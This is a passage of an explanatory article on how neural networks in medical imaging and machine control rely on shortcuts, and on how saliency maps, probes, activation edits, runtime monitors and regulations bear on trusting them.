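|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
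| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. The rise from 0.739 to 0.899 at the original hospitals is more informative, because the amount of disease stayed the same and the only change was in how well the hospital predicted disease.

The network trained on pooled hospital data scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756, so pooling didn't necessarily make the network worse. But its score of 0.931 was a misleading measure of how well it could recognise pneumonia.

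Cropping out obvious marks would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient were strong clues, but on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients. Only by looking through the images did the researchers discover that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

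### Letters beside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). They combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with more than 100,000 negative images from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

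The letters that mark a patient's left or right side looked different in the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, four raised the odds more for the negative image, and none lowered them as much for the positive one. The swap changed the input rather than the activations, and it is direct evidence that the markers affected the diagnosis. This test used only one pair of images, so it can't establish how much the markers mattered overall.

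According to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, DeGrave thought such systems were rarely or never used clinically. Several hospitals had apparently installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

### Race in an X-ray

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally assumed nobody could do. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks for this task in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 for patients from the collections used in training and 0.96 to 0.98 for patients from other collections. On mammograms, it was 0.81.

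The researchers tested several possible explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, breast density and age together reached 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race from cropped and noisy images, and the signal did not come from any single part of the body.

The researchers trained these networks specifically to output race. The result shows that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease uses it. If a diagnostic network did use it and made more errors for one group, a radiologist checking the images could not tell. Gichoya and colleagues therefore consider the risk enormous.

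### Do current medical models still do this?

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained mostly on unlabelled images, and add a small classifier that reads its activations. In pathology, the images show stained tissue, and laboratories differ in how they stain and scan it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a score comparing how strongly cancer type and medical centre determine which images a model places close together. Cancer type had the stronger effect in only one model, Virchow2. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) adds that a classifier could identify the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy from the activations of all but one of the ten models in that study. Mistakes about the tissue could be traced to images of other tissue from the same centre.

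Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models. For each small piece of a slide, they measured the distance in latent space to the five nearest pieces with the same biology from other centres. They compared it with the distance to the five nearest pieces with different biology from the same centre. If the second group is closer, the centre outweighs the biology. Here are three of the pathology models and a general image model, DINOv2-B, on slides that contain either tumour or normal tissue:

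| Model | Tumour or normal, accuracy | Medical centre, accuracy | Pieces where the centre outweighs the biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 13% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 65% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 35% |

A hospital that looked only at the first column would see little difference between the three pathology models. DINOv2-B, which learned from ordinary images, did better in the last column than 12 of the 20 pathology models. Specialised training can evidently strengthen a model's encoding of which laboratory an image came from, as well as its encoding of the biology.

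Even when a model's activations reveal which hospital an image came from, a disease classifier may not rely on that information, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. The review cites an experiment by Zhang (2026), who trained a filter to remove information about the hospital from UNI's activations. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of what the classifier needed to detect disease was therefore separate from the information about the hospital. The review also warns that such filters can remove useful information, because hospitals treat different groups of patients.

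Whether a shortcut does harm depends largely on how the final classifier is trained. If one centre supplies most of the cancer cases, the classifier can learn to use the centre to predict cancer. Grisi and colleagues found that the more strongly biological information outweighed centre information in a model, the less performance it lost to such shortcuts.

In chest X-rays, a well-known shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung is the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network that relies on drains will find patients who have already been treated and miss those who still need help. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 for patients with drains and 0.770 for those without. The researchers attached 17 probes to MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text,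 and found a much smaller gap at the last probe, 0.840 against 0.812. These figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because if the researchers compared patients who had drains only with others who had drains, as their counts suggest, detecting drains would not have helped.

In the later layers, the probes became much more confident about patients with collapsed lungs, whether or not they had drains. This would also happen if the network were recognising the disease rather than using the drain as a shortcut. Better evidence of a shortcut is that among healthy patients, the probes' predictions were further from 50:50 for those with a drain. But another program had labelled the drains in those images, and of five images that the researchers checked by eye, three marked "no drain" contained one. The researchers also found that the predicted probabilities were too extreme, which matters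 to a doctor deciding how far to trust a figure such as 90%.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5, a general-purpose model, on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that combine a description of a patient with images. GPT-5 scored 80.89 with the images and 67.56 without them. The text contains legitimate clues, so answering correctly without the images isn't necessarily a fault, but the score of 80.89 doesn't measure how well GPT-5 reads scans.

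### Saliency maps

The most common explanation of a medical image classifier is a saliency map, a coloured overlay that highlights the pixels that most influence the output. The simplest version colours each pixel by ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score f changes as pixel i gets brighter.

A pixel's slope doesn't always show how much that pixel contributes to the score. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, and an image has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The first pixel has the larger slope, but the whole score comes from the second. DeGrave and colleagues used a method that multiplies the slope by the difference between each pixel and the same pixel in a reference image, and averages over many reference images and points between each reference and the image. With a black reference image, where both pixels are 0, the method would assign 0 to the first pixel and 2 to the second.

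In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrawing the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change drastically. Simple gradient maps passed, as did Grad-CAM, which is popular in medicine. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the later layers became random. These maps mostly traced edges in the picture, which looks convincing because objects have edges.

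Arun and colleagues (2021) applied this test and three others to eight methods on chest X-rays, in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Every method failed at least one test. Five failed the randomisation test on images of collapsed lungs, and two failed it on images of pneumonia.

Another way to judge a saliency map is to measure how much it overlaps with the area a radiologist marks. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines for ten conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven agreed with the outlines significantly less than another radiologist did. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

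Low agreement can mean either that the map is wrong about the network or that the network relies on the wrong parts of the image. DeGrave and colleagues' maps were useful because they highlighted markers and image corners that no radiologist would use. The researchers treated the maps as guesses, which they then tested by editing the X-rays.

### Reading features inside medical models

Some researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to medical models to look for more specific features. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal et al., 2024) used one on an X-ray model, labelled the features with the help of existing radiology reports, and assembled new reports from the labels. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le et al., 2024) found features that correlated with the number of particular cells in the tissue, such as plasma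 cells. Cell counts provide evidence from outside the network about what a feature represents, which a plausible label alone doesn't. But the correlation doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on the feature.

The most ambitious claim so far comes from a model of DNA. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, some of which carry chemical tags called methyl groups. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on such data, and built a classifier on top of it to detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Wang and colleagues (2026) examined it:

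1. Probes could read both the methylation and the length of a fragment from the last layer.
2. A sparse autoencoder and a slope-based measure of influence pointed to nine features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.
3. The activations for different lengths formed a U-shaped curve. It bent in distinctive ways near lengths that have a biological meaning, such as 167 base pairs, the length of DNA wrapped around one protein core plus a linking piece.
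4. The researchers then set Pleiades aside and trained a simple statistical model on fragment lengths alone. It used 11 measurements, chosen from 2,478 candidates.

The training data came from 81 people. On 25 people from a separate group, the simple model based on fragment length had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A similar model based on methylation scored 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). The intervals overlap substantially, so there is only weak evidence that fragment length is the better signal. Adding methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised the AUC to 0.84. The combined model did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which is a hint that it doesn't simply detect any brain damage.

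Only the test on 25 new people checks the finding outside the network. It supports the claim that fragment length carries some information about who has the diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that the cause could be the disease or how the samples were collected, and they did no laboratory experiments to find out which. Wang and colleagues describe the work as a way to choose which hypotheses to test, and larger studies are under way. That is a reasonable use of the method, and the explanation doesn't have to meet nearly as high a standard as it would for diagnosis.

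### Simple models, better tests or a look inside

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She says a separate explanation of such a model can't be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. In one of her examples, the saliency maps for why a picture might be a husky and why it might be a flute are nearly identical. She also argues that simple models don't have to be less accurate, especially when the data are already meaningful quantities such as blood pressure and age.

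Rudin's case is strongest for that kind of data and harder to make for scans, where the raw input is pixels. She points to networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training examples, so that a doctor can see which examples the network used. But the comparison takes place in a latent space. If two patches of tissue are close together in that space because the same laboratory stained them, the doctor will see two similar pictures and may not realize why the network matched them.

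In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept the use of opaque models but distrust explanations of their outputs. They point out that a map can highlight part of a lung without showing what about that part affected the output. The doctor then assumes it was whatever seems medically sensible, and is falsely reassured. They recommend thorough validation instead, including on data from other hospitals, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use.

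DeGrave and colleagues had already argued that validation may not be enough, because some shortcuts work everywhere. Networks can predict a patient's sex from X-rays taken at hospitals outside their training data, so a network that relies on sex could pass a test at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues make the same point about chest drains, which are common wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

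Testing a network on patients without drains would expose a drain shortcut without looking inside the network, but only if someone thinks of drains. Internal analysis seems most useful for suggesting which patients to test separately and which parts of the image to edit. It doesn't have to be complete for this, and a false lead only leads to some extra testing. Current methods aren't complete enough to certify that a network has no shortcuts.

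### What explanations do to doctors' errors

Even a correct explanation helps patients only if it improves a decision. In a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians judged the cause of patients' breathing failure. The AI predictions they saw came from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant areas when the model was biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

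| AI advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

Clinicians should have been able to see from the heat maps that the model was biased, but the improvement of about two points was small enough to be due to chance. The study used written cases, so its results may not reflect how doctors behave with real patients.

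In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 doctors advice about chest X-rays, explained either by highlighting a region of the X-ray or by showing comparison images. When the advice was correct, highlighting made doctors more accurate than comparison images did. But doctors also trusted advice with highlighting more readily, whether it was right or wrong.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

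American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2024, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles saying that manufacturers should communicate a device's purpose, development and performance, and its logic "when available". Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends describing the model, its data, its known limitations and its performance in different patient groups. Neither document is binding or requires a manufacturer to show how activations lead to a diagnosis.

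The EU AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Hospitals must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Manufacturers must supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a list of specific uses, not for medical devices in general.

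Most of these duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly. The Act doesn't specify a test that explanations must pass, so a manufacturer could still supply saliency maps that would look much the same if the network's weights were random.

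## Trust in systems that control machines

Unlike a diagnostic network, which gives its answer to a doctor, a network that steers a machine changes its own next input. If it moves a robot arm too far, the next camera image shows the result, and the next command has to start from the arm's new position. Because a controller chooses actions for their consequences, it needs a world model in the dynamics sense, which is a rule for how each action changes the state, or an equivalent.

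### A step in the world and a step in latent space

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a condition for such a rule that researchers can test. Let f be the true rule of the environment, so that action a in state s leads to the state f(s, a). The system receives observations, such as images, and an encoder turns them into a latent vector, r(s). A second learned function, f̂, predicts the next latent vector from the present one and an action. The latent dynamics are accurate if, for every state and action,

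f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

The left side of the equation is the latent state predicted for the next step. The right side is the encoding of the state reached by taking that step in the real environment. The encoder must also give different states different latent vectors. Otherwise a system could satisfy the equation by encoding every state as the same point, which would be useless.

Suppose a cart is at the 1-metre mark on a rail, rolling either right or left at 0.5 metres per second. A single photograph looks the same in both cases, so an encoder that uses only that photograph gives both states the same latent vector. From that vector, f̂ can make only one prediction, although 0.02 seconds later the cart will be at 1.01 metres if it was rolling right and 0.99 metres if it was rolling left.

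Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure how well a system meets the equation with rollout consistency:

1. They record a run, including every action, and encode its beginning.
2. They apply f̂ repeatedly with the recorded actions, without showing the system any later observations.
3. After H steps, they compare the predicted latent vector with the one the encoder computes from what really happened.

The score is an R² over many runs, given as a percentage, and a perfect model scores 100% at every H. A separate check uses probes to test whether the latent vectors preserve the state.

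A low rollout consistency score doesn't prove that a controller will fail. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider started with a planner that used a perfect simulator. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions, probes still read the state perfectly, but rollout consistency and the planner's reward both fell. When they added noise to the encoder instead, rollout consistency collapsed, but the reward could stay high.

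### Three systems on three simple machines

They then tested three systems that learn latent dynamics. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own latent vectors, and a separate planner uses it after training. The tasks were Pendulum (swing a pole upright), CartPole (do the same by moving a cart) and Reacher (bring the tip of a two-part arm to a target). They trained one version of each system on the exact positions and velocities and another on images, with four training runs per version and task.

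Here are some of the results for CartPole. The last two rows are for versions that received a single image together with the true velocities:

| System and input | Rollout consistency, 10 steps | Rollout consistency, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, exact state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, exact state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, exact state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
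| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward in both rows, but in one of them its predictions 30 steps ahead were nearly useless. LeWM predicted well from an image and velocities but failed the task. Ranking the two by reward alone would have put the less accurate model of the cart first.

With images alone, all three systems' predictions diverged from the real movement of the cart and pole within 30 steps, which the paper gives as 0.6 seconds in one place and 0.3 seconds in another. Across the three tasks, probes usually read positions well, with errors 0 to 7% as large as those of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels. For velocities, errors were 3 to 22% of the control's, and the versions trained on images did much worse than those trained on exact states.

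Missing velocities explain part of the problem. When the researchers supplied them to the version of TD-MPC2 that saw three images at a time, its consistency after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. The same change didn't help DreamerV3. The form of the input also matters. When LeWM received the exact state after a fixed, reversible scrambling that preserved all the information, it could still solve the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three.

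Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may succeed through task-specific shortcuts, or that the networks that choose actions and estimate future rewards contain predictive information that makes up for the poor latent dynamics. The recorded runs used random actions to cover many states, so some of the errors may lie in states that a trained controller rarely visits. This would also explain the high rewards, but the errors could still matter if somebody bumped into a machine and pushed it into one of those states.

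LeWM with exact states solved CartPole with a consistency of 99.9%, so the abstract's claim that none of the systems solves its task by accurately modelling the dynamics is too strong. The researchers describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model. Three simple, deterministic tasks are enough to provide counterexamples, but they don't show how common the problem is in larger systems.

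### Plans in a network without an explicit model

Research on the puzzle Sokoban gives good support to the idea that a network that chooses actions can contain predictive information. In the version studied, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no component trained to predict the next state. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

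The researchers fitted linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. The decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

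To test whether the agent follows these plans, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction of the long route to those at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
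| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. This makes the box result in the first layer not very convincing, though the third-layer result is still convincing.

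A plan is different from a rule for what actions do. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) came closer to finding such a rule by examining the weights of a Sokoban network. Some of the weights encode how each action changes a position, and the network uses them to extend its planned routes. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model.

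So a controller can look ahead without a component labelled "world model". None of these studies checked whether DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2 does so, and the theorem about general agents by Richens and colleagues doesn't specify where in a network a world model would be. Sokoban was also a favourable case, because the network's layout matches the board square by square.

### Redirecting a predicted collision

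If a machine plans with a learned model, an engineer may want to use the model to predict what would happen under different conditions, such as an approaching object moving faster. The mountain-car edit changed only one predicted picture. For this use, an edit has to change the sequence of predictions that follows, and those predictions have to be correct for the new conditions.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tried this with a recurrent network that simulates two discs moving and colliding in a box. Its hidden state is a vector z of 192 numbers. The procedure changes the velocity of one disc:

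1. Run the network on 1,024 cases with and without a changed velocity, and record the difference in z each time.
2. Find a few directions, U, that account for as much of these differences as possible.
3. Fit a linear rule that calculates how far to move along each direction, c, from the discs' present positions and velocities and the requested change.
4. For a new case, replace z with z + Uc once, then let the network predict 12 steps without any further observations or edits.

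Four directions were enough, but one or two were not, and the researchers didn't test three. They then repeated the procedure unchanged on three newly trained networks. Two passed, but in the third, too few of the cases without a collision met all the criteria. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks. Zhang's edits to the Atari simulators had no such comparison. The same four directions also worked for most requests to change a disc's horizontal and vertical velocity together, although they had been fitted using only one change at a time.

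The network's state is not confined to these four directions. In Liu and Chen's approximation of its dynamics, less than 3% of an edit's strength remains in them after one step, and the rest spreads through the other hidden numbers. The directions are convenient for making edits, but they provide little information about how the network stores the discs.

Predictions after edits to position were accurate enough to pass the basic test, but so were predictions after a random edit or no edit at all, so passing was not evidence that the position edits worked. Presumably the changes in position were so small that the original prediction was already within the permitted error. Without the comparison, the position edits would have looked as successful as the velocity edits.

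The test world was very small, and the network received exact numbers rather than images. Its training data included trajectories with changed velocities. The network took no actions during the tests, so the results cover only how objects move by themselves. They don't show how well an edit would predict the effect of a robot's own movements.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Several of these models complete more than 90% of tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated exercises with a robot arm, but a model with a high score can still fail when an object is moved slightly. In an example from *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), a model puts a tin of alphabet soup into a basket, but drops the soup on the floor when the basket is moved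 five centimetres to the left. The paper cites tests by Zhou and colleagues in which small changes in the positions of objects reduced the success rate of two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, to 0%. A newer model, π0.5, reached at most 38%.

Removing the instruction shows how much some models rely on the scene. These are success rates in three groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Model | Instruction | Goal | Object | Spatial |
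|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Normal | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| π0.5 | Empty | 6% | 22% | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 98.8% | 99.2% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Empty | 12% | 96% | 58% |

In the "Object" group, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without an instruction, apparently because it can infer the task from the objects on the table. If an operator asked for something unusual in a familiar scene, the robot could do the usual task instead. Probes could still easily read the instruction from the models' activations, which is another case of information that is present but has little influence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation edits to trace where changes to the wording take effect in π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7.

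Grant and colleagues also recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them, step by step, while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. π0.5 then followed the movements of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real UR10e arm, inserted activations made the robot carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials with one arrangement and 18 of 26 with another, while inserting random directions never did. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on the wrong block or on nothing.

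Grant and colleagues conclude that the models replay movements tied to fixed coordinates and don't understand the scene. The inserted activations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because in the simulated tests they came from two late layers of the part that generates movements. By that stage, even a robot that understood the scene very well would have turned "pick up the cup" into directions for reaching a particular place, and replaying those directions in another scene would send its arm to the wrong place too. The models also failed when real objects were moved slightly and no activations were edited, which is better evidence.

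In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenVLA has an internal world model. Their probes predicted how the encoded scene would change from one moment to the next better from the model's activations than from the encoded scene alone. But the activations also contain information about the movement the model is about to make. The scene and the movement together largely determine what happens next, so the probes may have combined the two without the model having done so. A fairer test would use a baseline that received both the encoded scene and the movement.

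### Steering the arm

Other researchers try to change a robot's behavior by editing its model's activations, without retraining it. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons whose output vectors promote words such as "slow" or "up", and held those neurons at a fixed value. In simulation, "fast" neurons made the arm move 28% further on average than "slow" ones. With a UR5 arm, the "low" edit produced lower movements, but "high" made little difference. In the speed test on that arm, the researchers only recorded the edited model's commands, while the arm carried out the unedited ones. They measured height and speed but didn't report whether the edits affected task success.

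Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, edit only when a linear probe's reading leaves a permitted range, and then make the smallest change that brings it back. If the probe has weights W and reads ξ̂, and the upper limit is ξmax, the change to the activations is

u = (ξmax − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

For example, suppose W is (3, 4), the probe reads a height of 12 centimetres and the limit is 10. Then u is −2 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.24, −0.32), which lowers the reading by 2. As with the story about the door, the actual height may not change to match the reading. Buurmeijer and colleagues report that π0.5 stayed within its limits more often, in simulation and on a real arm, while still doing its tasks, and that the method added about 1% to the computing time.

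Strong edits can be dangerous. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that a large fixed edit often causes abrupt motions that spoil the task, and proposes adjusting the edit's strength as the robot moves. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering towards one mug changed the robot's path and pace, but the arm still went to a different mug first. Methods like these may be useful for adjusting style or speed, but none of the evidence supports relying on them alone to keep a robot arm away from a person.

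### Readings from a running machine

Engineers can monitor a controller's internal activations while it runs, without editing them. If the controller predicts latent vectors, a monitor can compare each prediction with the vector computed from the camera a moment later and slow the machine when the two do not match. A mismatch might indicate a slippery floor or a heavier load than usual. A monitor can also detect unfamiliar states by measuring how far the current activations are from those seen in testing. This check would have to be sensitive, since moving a basket by five centimetres may cause a failure while barely changing the activations.

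False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. It would raise 36 false alarms an hour, and the operators would soon switch it off. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

Readings are probably most useful after an accident. If the machine stored its activations, engineers can check whether a probe can read the obstacle from them. If so, they can edit that information and see whether the command changes. This helps distinguish failing to perceive the obstacle from failing to act on it, which require different repairs. Engineers should choose carefully what to store. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over 50 movement tokens, then rebuilt them with a sparse autoencoder. The rebuilt activations matched the averaged ones with an R² above 0.95,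 but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when it used them.

Readings of a network's world model depend on the same cameras and the same network as the controller. If the network misclassifies a person as a coat stand, an accurate probe will also indicate a coat stand. A light curtain that cuts the power when someone crosses it and a speed limit set in separate hardware both work regardless of what the network computes.

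Readings of a network's world model do not replace testing, but testing also has limits. If a robot completes 50 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, includes a performance level common for industrial robots that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure. Engineers therefore usually assign safety functions to simple mechanisms whose failure rates they can calculate from their parts, and restrict the more complicated controller to conditions in which they have tested it.

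### Rules for machinery and vehicles

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not cause actions outside a defined task and space of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. An outside body must also assess safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. It is less clear how far these duties extend to a network whose weights stay fixed once the machine is in use.

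For cars, UN Regulation 157 has set rules for automated lane keeping since 2021. The system must detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and alert the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must stop the car with as little risk as possible. Manufacturers must pass a safety management audit and tests on tracks and public roads, and the car must record when the system was active and when it issued such an alert. The voluntary standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, for example when a camera system misjudges an unusual object.

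Reading a network's activations could help with several of these duties, particularly recognising unfamiliar conditions and investigating accidents. But a manufacturer can fulfil every duty listed here without explaining any of the activations, because regulators judge what the vehicle does. The predictions in CartPole went wrong after 0.6 seconds, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres in that time.
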